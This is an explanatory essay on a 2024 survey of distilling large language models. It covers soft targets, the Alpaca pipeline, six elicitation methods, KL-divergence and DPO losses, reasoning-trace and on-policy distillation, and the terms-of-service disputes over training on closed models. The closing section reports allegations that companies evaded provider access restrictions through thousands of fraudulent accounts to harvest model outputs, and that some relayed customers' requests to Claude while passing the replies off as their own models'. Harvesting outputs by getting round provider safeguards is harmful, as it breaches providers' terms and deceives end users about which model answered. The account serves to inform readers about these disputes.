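# Distilling proprietary language models into open ones: the survey by Xu and colleagues (2024)

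## What the survey claims, and how a teacher model is made to produce training data

Knowledge distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A large language model writes by computing the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, and repeating. A teacher of this kind can write the student's training material, including questions, answers, worked solutions and textbooks. In February 2024 Xiaohan Xu and eight co-authors, from the University of Hong Kong, the University of Maryland, Microsoft and other institutions, published "A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models", which classifies the many ways of distilling these models.

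Most of the work the survey covers uses closed models to train open-weight ones. A model's weights are the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and sells access through a website or an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading example. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's LLaMA or Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, anyone can download the weights and train them further. In late 2023, according to *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), most people believed that open models still lagged behind GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, though by a shrinking margin.

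That situation made distillation attractive, because a university group that could not build a GPT-4 could still buy its answers. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) name two obstacles to building an instruction-following model on an academic budget: obtaining a strong base model and obtaining good instruction data. Meta's release of LLaMA in early 2023 removed the first obstacle, and a closed model could supply the data.

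### From copying probabilities to ordering text

The word "distillation" comes from work on making models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, started from the observation that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier gives some probability to every label. For a photograph of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". Those ratios show how the network generalises, and an ordinary training label ("BMW") doesn't include them.

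The trouble is that the small probabilities are too small to affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore softened them. If z_i is the network's raw score for label i, its probability is

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.00005. At T = 5 they are about 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, and a student can learn from the difference between the last two. The student trains at the same high temperature to match these "soft targets", and goes back to T = 1 for use.

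On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller student network made 146 when trained the usual way and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft targets. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against the label 3, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

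Researchers later applied the same process to language models. DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters than Google's BERT and keeps 97% of its performance, according to figures collected in *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

This recipe needs the teacher's full table of probabilities, but GPT-4 customers get only text. To distill a closed model, researchers therefore prompt it, save what it writes, and train the student on that text. They call this black-box distillation, while white-box distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities or internal states. A written answer is one draw from the teacher's distribution, so each example holds much less information than a set of soft targets. However, examples are cheap, and the teacher can generate the questions as well as the answers.

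### How Xu and colleagues frame the field

Xu and colleagues describe three roles for distillation: transferring capabilities from closed models to open ones, compressing large models into small ones, and letting a model improve itself by acting as its own teacher. They organise the literature under three "pillars". "Algorithm" covers how to get knowledge out of the teacher and into the student. "Skill" covers what the student learns, such as following instructions or using tools. "Verticalization" covers adapting models to specialist fields such as law, medicine and finance. Throughout, they present distillation as a way to widen access, because people who cannot afford to train or license the best models would get something close to them.

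The first role sets the survey apart. Yang and colleagues, writing five months later, treat distillation mainly as compression, as do Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Knowledge distillation and dataset distillation of large language models*. For compression, the natural question is how much performance the smaller model keeps. Xu and colleagues are more interested in how to generate data, and they tie distillation closely to data augmentation, which means producing many training examples from a few.

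The survey's central contrast between proprietary and open-source models is blurred by a footnote in which Xu and colleagues count large open models, such as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-70B, as "proprietary". Anyone can download LLaMA-2-70B, read its probabilities and keep using it even if Meta stops distributing it, none of which is true of GPT-4. Under the wider definition, a transfer from "proprietary" to "open-source" may just be a transfer from a large model to a small one, which is the same as the compression role. This matters little in practice, since most of the projects in the survey's main table used an OpenAI model as the teacher.

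Xu and colleagues' claim that the gap between closed and open models has been "even filled" is harder to defend. They cite another survey, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) by Zhao and colleagues, rather than an experiment. Zhao and colleagues did run their own tests, but the results are evidence against the claim. They tested eight open models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, two of the best-known models distilled from OpenAI's. The open models did poorly at mathematical reasoning, at using tools and at tasks that involve interacting with an environment. Zhao and colleagues warn that these findings apply only to the small model sizes they tested. Even so, the citation doesn't support the claim, whether or not the gap closed later.

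### The pipeline, with Alpaca as the example

Xu and colleagues describe distillation in four stages. The developer steers the teacher towards a skill or field with an instruction, gives it some seed data to work from, collects what it generates, and trains the student on the result. They compress the first three stages into one equation:

D = {Parse(o, s) : o ~ p_T(o | I ⊕ s), s ~ S}

The symbols mean the following.

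- S is the seed data, and s is one sample from it.
- I is the instruction or template that tells the teacher what to do.
- ⊕ joins two pieces of text, so I ⊕ s is the complete prompt.
- p_T is the teacher's probability distribution over texts, and o is one text drawn from it, meaning whatever the teacher happens to write in reply to that prompt.
- Parse turns the raw reply into a training example, usually a pair (x, y) of question and answer.
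- D is the finished dataset.

A separate equation describes the fourth stage, in which training adjusts the student's parameters to minimise a loss on D, summed over the skills the developer wants to teach.

Alpaca, which a Stanford group released in March 2023, fits the scheme well. Its seed data, S, is the set of 175 tasks from *Self-Instruct*, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had published three months earlier. Each task was written by hand and consists of an instruction and an example of carrying it out. The teacher was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that could already follow instructions. In the generation script, *generate instruction*, s is by default three of the seed tasks, I is a prompt that lists the requirements for new tasks, and o is a long reply containing many new tasks. According to the project's README, *stanford alpaca*, the instructions were generated 20 at a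 time, which cut the cost a good deal.

In the parse step, the script splits the reply into instruction, input and output. It drops instructions that look unusable because they open with "Write a program", a punctuation mark or a non-English character. Taori and colleagues ran this until they had 52,000 distinct instructions with answers, for which OpenAI charged less than $500. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the data in three hours on eight A100 graphics processors, which would cost under $100 to rent. The total of under $600 covers only the last step, since Meta had already paid for LLaMA and OpenAI had paid for the teacher.

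Five of the Stanford researchers who built Alpaca compared its answers blind with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and covered everyday requests such as emails and social media posts, and the researchers acknowledge its limits. They also found that Alpaca invented facts more often than its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

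Parse is the only quality control in the equation, and Alpaca's Parse does not check whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues checked 200 items from their own data, which the older GPT-3 had generated. They found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct output and 54% were sound in every part. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human-written data, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn something about following instructions even from a wrong answer in the right format.

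They also measured the effect of a better teacher by keeping the questions, having text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers, and training GPT-3 again. Human ratings rose by 10%. Adding more data helped little after 16,000 instructions. *REFINE-AF* (2025) still uses the Alpaca prompt, generating 15,000 instructions for a system that adds reinforcement learning.

### Six ways to get data out of a teacher

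Within this pipeline, Xu and colleagues distinguish six methods of elicitation, their term for getting the teacher to produce training data. The last column of the table covers what is technically possible, not what a provider's terms allow.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Possible with a closed teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling | Existing questions | The teacher's answers | Yes |
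| Expansion | A few example tasks | New tasks like them, with answers | Yes |
| Data curation | Topics, function names or other meta-information | New tasks or whole texts, written from scratch | Yes |
| Feature | A text | The teacher's probabilities or internal states for that text | No |
| Feedback | The student's own answers | Rankings, scores or corrections | Yes, if the feedback is text |
| Self-knowledge | The student's own answers | The answers that pass a filter or score well | No outside teacher needed |

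In labeling, expansion and data curation, the teacher writes the answer y. The three methods differ only in where the question x comes from. In labeling, it comes from an existing collection. In expansion, the teacher writes it after reading some examples c, so x ~ p_T(x | I ⊕ c). In data curation, the teacher writes it from a piece of meta-information m, such as a topic, instead of examples.

Labeling is the simplest method, but it is limited by the collection of questions. Academic collections tend to wrap old language tasks in templates, so their questions do not sound much like real requests. Real conversations with chatbots are more natural, but they raise privacy problems and their number is finite.

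Expansion gets around the shortage, since 175 tasks can become 52,000, but a model asked for new tasks tends to repeat the most probable ones, along with any bias in the seeds. Wang and colleagues therefore accepted a new instruction only if its word overlap with every earlier one was below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found too little variety within individual tasks. When they had GPT-3 write test sentences for a grammar checker, nearly all of the sentences were grammatical, so they had it generate the label first ("ungrammatical") and then a sentence to match.

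Data curation reduces repetition in the generated data by varying the prompts. The survey's main example is phi-1, a small Microsoft model for writing Python code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that most code on the internet is poor teaching material because it depends on other files, does nothing interesting, or lacks explanation. So they had GPT-3.5 write textbooks on varied topics and for varied audiences, and then exercises with solutions, varying the function names.

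In their section on data curation, Xu and colleagues describe only the synthetic part of phi-1's training data, about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and 180 million of exercises. Most of the training data was human-written code, about 6 billion tokens filtered from more than 35 billion. GPT-4 labeled about 100,000 samples for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those labels filtered the rest.

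Gunasekar and colleagues report enough intermediate results to show roughly what each ingredient contributed. They tested a 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions.

| Training data | HumanEval problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.1% |
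| The same, then synthetic exercises | 45% |

The textbooks of the title add less than the filter does. The biggest gain comes from the exercises, by far the smallest dataset. They also raised the score of the full-size model, phi-1, from 29% to 50.6%, which put it slightly ahead of its teacher's 47% with only 1.3 billion parameters. Like the benchmark problems, the exercises describe a function to be completed in Python, so practice at that exact format probably explains part of the gain. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain it, because Gunasekar and colleagues removed near-copies of HumanEval problems and saw improvements on other kinds of coding as well.

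The next model in the series, phi-1.5, relied much more on the teacher. As *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes, Microsoft used 20,000 chosen topics to generate roughly 20 billion more tokens about common sense and general knowledge, and the 6 billion tokens of filtered code became the only part that was not synthetic. More recently, *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that organising synthetic textbooks at the level of the whole book makes them better training data. The weakness of curation is that it depends on whoever picks the topics, because anything they leave out becomes a gap in what the student learns. The phi-1.5 researchers stress how much iteration and judgement it took to choose the topics.

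The feature method is Hinton's idea applied to language models. The teacher reads a text and records its full probability distribution for each token, or the activations inside its layers, and the student learns to match them. This detailed information can preserve much of the teacher's performance. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a method called MiniLLM cut a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to about half its size with no loss on instruction-following tests. A much smaller student can run out of capacity. One model 39 times smaller than its teacher kept 56% of the performance, though on a different and harder set of tasks. The main obstacle is that the method needs access to the teacher's weights. Xu and colleagues add that students of open-weight teachers may end up weaker than students of GPT-4 because GPT-4 was the better teacher in early 2024.

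In the feedback method, the student answers first and the teacher responds. The teacher may rank several answers, which yields preference data, or correct a faulty one. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. In PERsD, the teacher used error messages to repair the student's broken code. This method targets the mistakes a particular student makes, but the feedback becomes outdated as the student improves, and getting more means paying for the teacher again. Xu and colleagues list as an open problem that aligning a student this way depends on the amount of preference data and the teacher's ability. One variant uses the teacher's probability distribution over the student's text as feedback, so it does not work with a closed model.

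In self-knowledge, a model generates its own training data instead of relying on an outside teacher. The original Self-Instruct is an example, since GPT-3 was trained on data it had generated. Alpaca is not, because its teacher was text-davinci-003 and its student was LLaMA, although the survey's table lists it under both self-knowledge and expansion. Xu and colleagues value the method because the model's improvement isn't limited by a fixed teacher's ability. But training a model on its own unfiltered output mostly reinforces what it already does, so any improvement depends almost entirely on the filter. LMSI, one project they describe, has the model solve each problem several times and keeps the reasoning that leads to the most common answer. This filters out occasional errors, but errors the model makes every time remain in the training data.

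## How instruction following, reasoning and specialist skills are trained into the student

Once the teacher has produced a dataset, the developer has to choose a loss, the number that training drives down. The simplest choice is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the teacher's answers more probable under the student:

L_SFT = E[ −log p_S(y | x) ], with x ~ X and y ~ p_T(y | x)

Here x is a question, y is the teacher's answer, and p_S(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to that answer. The loss is a sum over the answer's tokens. If the student assigns the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss, and if it assigns 0.1, the token adds 2.3. SFT needs only the teacher's text, so it works with any teacher. About four-fifths of the projects in Xu and colleagues' main table use only SFT.

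### Losses that use probabilities or preferences

A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can compare whole distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. It has two directions, which give different results when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly:

Forward KL = Σ_t p_T(t) log( p_T(t) / p_S(t) )

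Reverse KL = Σ_t p_S(t) log( p_S(t) / p_T(t) )

Suppose a text begins "The film was", and only three next words are possible.

| | "good" | "great" | "purple" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | | |
| Student A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Student B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Forward KL slightly favours student A, which keeps both of the teacher's preferred words but writes "purple" a third of the time. Reverse KL clearly favours student B, which underuses "great" but rarely writes nonsense. Xu and colleagues suggest that forward KL can therefore lead to hallucinations, while reverse KL reduces variety. They report that forward KL suits translation, where few answers are acceptable, and reverse KL suits dialogue.

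Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes forward KL divergence, because its loss, averaged over the teacher's answers, equals the forward KL plus a constant that the student can't change. Computing reverse KL requires the teacher's probability for whatever the student writes, which a closed model's text doesn't include.

The remaining objectives use preference data. For a question x, the teacher has judged one answer, y_w, better than another, y_l. In the older approach, the developer first trains a reward model r to give the better answer a higher score:

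L_RM = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss shrinks as the gap between the two scores widens. In a second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the student, now written π, to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π_ref is the student before this stage and β sets how closely the new version must stay to the old one. Without the second term, the student could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

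Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages. The best possible student under the objective above is π_ref with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Turned round, that relation expresses the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same question, which leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

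L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without the student having to generate any text. *Zephyr* (2023) applied this to Mistral 7B, first using SFT on UltraChat, a set of dialogues from ChatGPT, and then DPO on GPT-4's judgements in UltraFeedback. The resulting model outscored Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size, on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. However, GPT-4 also marks MT-Bench, and *Zephyr* acknowledges that GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it and towards long answers that may be wrong.

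### Instruction following and the problem of style

The same doubt applies to much of the early work on instruction following. Vicuna is a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. It became known for reaching 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method for producing harder instructions. It starts from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and has ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. In each round, the script picks one of six prompts at random for each instruction. Five of them make the instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning, and the sixth produces a new, rarer instruction in the same field. A rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student worse at ordinary ones. The script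 also discards failures, such as an instruction that gets a short reply containing "sorry".

The process produced 250,000 instructions. The WizardLM researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them, to match the amount of data used to train Vicuna. Ten annotators compared the models' answers blind on 218 test instructions. WizardLM beat Vicuna, and on the hardest instructions it also beat ChatGPT, its teacher, winning 42.9% of comparisons and losing 35.0%. Over the whole test it lost to ChatGPT, winning 28.0% and losing 40.8%. Xu and colleagues report the win on hard instructions but leave out the overall loss.

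It's odd for a student to beat its teacher on hard questions while losing on the full set. The training data concentrated on complex instructions, so the result may be real. But annotators are also least likely to notice a wrong answer when the question is hard.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better.

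In automatic tests, by contrast, training on broad conversations did not improve the base model's score on any benchmark the researchers tried, including coding and general knowledge, and sometimes lowered it. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
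| 6,000 generated questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time, and a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. This nearly equalled the 83% rate at which a second answer from ChatGPT was also a list. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Some of the imitation was useful, since the students also became less toxic, like ChatGPT. But crowd workers without expertise could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

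Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and that a fine-tuning set a thousand times smaller can't replace that. In their experiments, a larger base model helped much more than further imitation data. Training a model to state facts it doesn't know may even teach it to guess. The last row of the table is compatible with their explanation, because a few thousand examples in the right format can help a model retrieve what it already knows.

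Xu and colleagues cite a study by Gudibande and colleagues for the finding that students copy ChatGPT's style without its accuracy. They also cite it for the claim that better instruction following requires a stronger teacher, but Gudibande and colleagues instead called for a stronger base model, meaning a stronger student. The difference matters because a university can buy access to a better teacher but can't easily pretrain a better student.

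They tested only SFT, simple ways of collecting data and students of up to 13 billion parameters, and they say that reinforcement learning or more careful data collection might do better. Most of their training text also consisted of finished answers, with little of the reasoning behind them.

### Reasoning traces

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues had Google's PaLM write a short rationale along with each answer, then trained small T5 student models on two tasks at once, predicting the answer and writing the rationale. The student can skip the rationale when in use, so running it takes no extra computation. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, a student 45 times smaller than PaLM beat it using only half of the available unlabelled examples. But PaLM worked from a few examples in its prompt, whereas the student had trained on that one task,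 so the result resembles the narrow imitation that worked for Gudibande and colleagues.

Orca, a Microsoft project from the same year, aimed to teach a model to reason across many tasks. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers took questions from FLAN-v2, a large collection of language tasks, and added instructions such as "explain like I'm five, think step-by-step" so that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would explain their answers. They then trained a LLaMA model on both the explanations and the answers. Orca's successor, Orca 2, also learned to pick a strategy suited to the task, since the approach that works best for a very large model may not work for a small one.

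The explanations used to train Orca came from general chat models prompted to show their working. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a teacher trained specifically to reason. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes first training an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero worked on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with no human-written reasoning to copy, and was rewarded for correct final answers and for using the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces also grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking.

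DeepSeek then built R1, a more readable model, and used about 800,000 samples from this work to fine-tune smaller open-weight Qwen and Llama models with plain SFT. The student based on Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the AIME problems on the first attempt. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, the model solved only 47.0%. *AraReasoner* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models on Arabic tasks, reports that the distilled 32-billion-parameter model also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

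Imitation worked very well here, with the same loss that Gudibande and colleagues had used without success. They had recommended improving the base model, and the student, Qwen2.5-32B, is a far stronger base model than the LLaMA models of 2023. The training data also differed, since a long trace shows each step of a method, and in mathematics a script can discard traces that end in a wrong answer. Mathematics also depends less on stored facts than Natural Questions does.

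### Training on the student's own text

When a student is trained by SFT on traces, its errors can compound, especially over long traces. It learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake may put it in a situation that no training example covered. If the student makes errors at a rate ε on the teacher's text, its total errors over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² in the worst case, so doubling the length of a trace can quadruple them.

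On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade it, token by token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give a common form of the grade:

r_t = log( p_T(y_t | c_t) / p_S(y_t | c_t) )

where y_t is the token the student chose and c_t is everything before it. In the earlier example, if student A writes "purple", its grade is log(0.04/0.33), or −2.1, and training makes the word less likely. If it writes "good", the grade is +0.34. Averaged over everything student A might write, the grade is −0.46, which is its reverse KL with the sign changed. Raising the average grade therefore lowers the reverse KL.

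Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for an entire solution, while on-policy distillation gives a signal at every token, which can save a lot of computing. For an 8-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and led to a higher score on AIME 2024. These figures exclude the computing needed to build the teacher. DeepSeek later used on-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4 to combine more than ten specialist models into one.

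A capable teacher model can still grade a student's output poorly. Song and Zheng describe mathematics experiments in which the teacher became less accurate at continuing a student's solution as the student's part grew longer. There is also some doubt about how much of the gain comes from the teacher. In one study they cover, researchers trained the student only on the 20% of tokens to which it gave the lowest probability. A fixed penalty worked about as well as the teacher's grades, which suggests that discouraging unlikely tokens accounted for much of the improvement in that case.

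Their survey also describes experiments on synthetic tasks, in which on-policy distillation with reverse KL taught students to carry out new combinations of steps more readily than to recall facts missing from their initial training. Forward KL transferred the facts better. This fits both the failure on Natural Questions and the success of R1's students, although the clearest evidence comes from synthetic tasks.

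This token-by-token grading isn't possible with a closed teacher, but researchers have found partial substitutes. GAD trains a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and uses its output as the student's reward. ROPD turns the differences between the teacher's and student's answers into a marking scheme for each question. Both methods give only one score for a whole answer.

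### Is a stronger closed teacher worth the lost detail?

Xu and colleagues thought that GPT-4's strength as a teacher might outweigh its unavailable probabilities. Results from Lim, Kim and colleagues in *GrayKD*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference, appear to contradict this. They write in their introduction that a student trained only on GPT-4's text did worse than one trained by SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open-weight model. But the closed teacher in their experiments was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4.

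The student had 360 million parameters, and the score was Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Teacher | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | SFT on human-written answers | 21.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | SFT on its text | 23.59 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Plain distillation of probabilities | 22.65 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | PromptKD | 25.49 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | MiniLLM, which uses reverse KL | 26.11 |

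The student trained on GPT-4o-mini's text scored higher than the one trained with the simplest way of using the small teacher's probabilities, but lower than those trained with the two more refined methods. It still beat the MiniLLM student on two of the five benchmarks. The measure may also have put it at a disadvantage, because a correct answer from GPT-4o-mini can share few words with the reference answers. The small teacher's students probably learned wording closer to the references for one of the tests, since the researchers had first trained that teacher, SmolLM2-1.7B, on human-written answers from the same collection.

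The experiment shows that a better training method can matter more than a better teacher, at least for a very small student. It doesn't show that closed models teach badly, since Lim and colleagues got their best result, 27.64, using GPT-4o-mini. They had it write three different rationales for each example and fed these to a temporary extension of the student, which then supplied probabilities for the student to learn from. This also avoids the usual requirement in white-box distillation that teacher and student split text into the same tokens.

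A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student, even when the teacher's probabilities are available. Song and Zheng describe pretraining experiments in which the student's size and training budget were fixed. Better teachers improved the student up to a point, then made it worse. More training for the student moved that point. A developer therefore has to choose a teacher that suits the student, which may not be the best model on the market.

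### Law, medicine and science

Specialist fields depend heavily on facts, which the evidence above suggests are harder to distill. LawyerLLaMA, a Chinese legal model in the survey, was therefore trained in two stages. Its developers first continued LLaMA's pretraining on a large body of legal text to supply knowledge of Chinese law. They then fine-tuned it on analyses of questions from the national judicial examination and on ChatGPT's answers to people seeking legal advice. The second stage teaches the model to apply the law to a particular case, but it also puts any legal errors in ChatGPT's answers into the training data.

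AlpaCare, a medical model, relies more directly on distillation. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA models on 52,000 machine-generated medical instructions and answers, much as the Stanford group did for general tasks with Alpaca. Xu and colleagues credit AlpaCare with "robust medical proficiency" but give no scores for it or for LawyerLLaMA. They also note that most medical projects mix distilled data with real data, such as doctor-patient conversations.

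Xu and colleagues present several scientific models as evidence of what knowledge distillation can do in a specialist field, although they describe only a minor role for distillation in these models, or none. K2, a geoscience model, is LLaMA-7B further pretrained on 5.5 billion tokens about geoscience and then instruction-tuned. AstroLLaMA-Chat also builds on continued pretraining, in its case on astronomy texts. Xu and colleagues name no teacher for xTrimoPGLM, a 100-billion-parameter protein model. They are more careful about finance, where they acknowledge that distillation from closed models is still "under-explored" and that most projects use continued pretraining or ordinary fine-tuning.

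## Terms of service and the disputes over training on closed models

Most of the projects described so far trained students on text from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms restricted that use. Xu and colleagues address this in two sentences and a footnote. In the abstract, they "firmly advocate for compliance with the legal terms" that govern these models. In the last sentence of their conclusion, they call it essential to follow providers' terms, "such as the restrictions on developing competitive products", and the footnote links to OpenAI's business terms. They introduce the appeal in the abstract with "Most importantly" in the October 2024 PDF, but with "Importantly" on the paper's web listing.

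There is some tension between this advice and the survey's main table, in which 64 of the 82 projects used a closed OpenAI model as a teacher, alone or with other teachers. Xu and colleagues don't say which of these projects complied with OpenAI's terms or had permission to depart from them. The list of papers that accompanies the survey, Tebmer's *Awesome-Knowledge-Distillation-of-LLMs* (2024), has a more prominent legal warning near the top, but no guidance on how to apply the terms either.

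### What the terms forbade

In 2024 OpenAI let customers use its models' output for most purposes, but not to develop models that compete with its own. Anthropic and Google had similar rules. It is unclear whether a university's free research model competes with OpenAI's, since it earns nothing but people can use it instead of paying OpenAI. The Stanford group behind Alpaca was cautious and released the model for academic research only, citing OpenAI's ban as one of its reasons. This kept Alpaca out of commercial use, but the group also published its data and method, which a company could copy. The public terms may not have applied to the Microsoft researchers who built phi-1 and Orca, because Microsoft had its own agreements with OpenAI.

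Open-weight models can come with restrictions too. The licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model's output to improve any other large language model. Meta relaxed this with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, allowing such training if the new model's name began with "Llama". DeepSeek went further with R1, whose licence expressly permits distillation. Xu and colleagues describe open models as free of "restrictive usage policies" in their introduction, but their conclusion correctly names Llama alongside ChatGPT as a model whose terms distillers must follow.

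### The accusations against Chinese companies

Providers rarely objected to academic distillation, and the public disputes began when student models became commercial rivals. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, but it published no data that outsiders could check. In February 2026, OpenAI took the complaint to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output.

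DeepSeek answered the first accusation when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages, some containing text generated by OpenAI's models. Even if both statements are true, there is still room for dispute, because a company can use a closed model for many other things, such as grading answers.

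Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the companies would have broken its rules even if they had not trained on the output.

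The alleged uses match methods in the survey's taxonomy. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is labeling, and to grade answers against a marking scheme, which is feedback. It also requested politically safe versions of questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use.

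Scale alone doesn't separate these campaigns from ordinary research. UltraChat, which academic researchers generated with ChatGPT and then published, contains 1.5 million dialogues, ten times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. In its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. Alpaca and UltraChat would fall outside that definition because their makers worked in the open. But the definition is narrower than a ban on building competing models, so a project that isn't "illicit" can still break the terms.

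The September report covers seven companies and much larger numbers.

| Company | Its models | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
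| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | SenseNova | – | no count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, but they cover different periods and different activities. Alibaba's is the clearest case of distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, converted the results into supervised fine-tuning data, and used that data for three versions of Qwen. At its peak the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, building infrastructure for its own research. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean reasoning traces it had already collected.

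Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its replies as coming from their own models. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and that both companies kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The rest of that traffic would be closer to unauthorised resale than to distillation.

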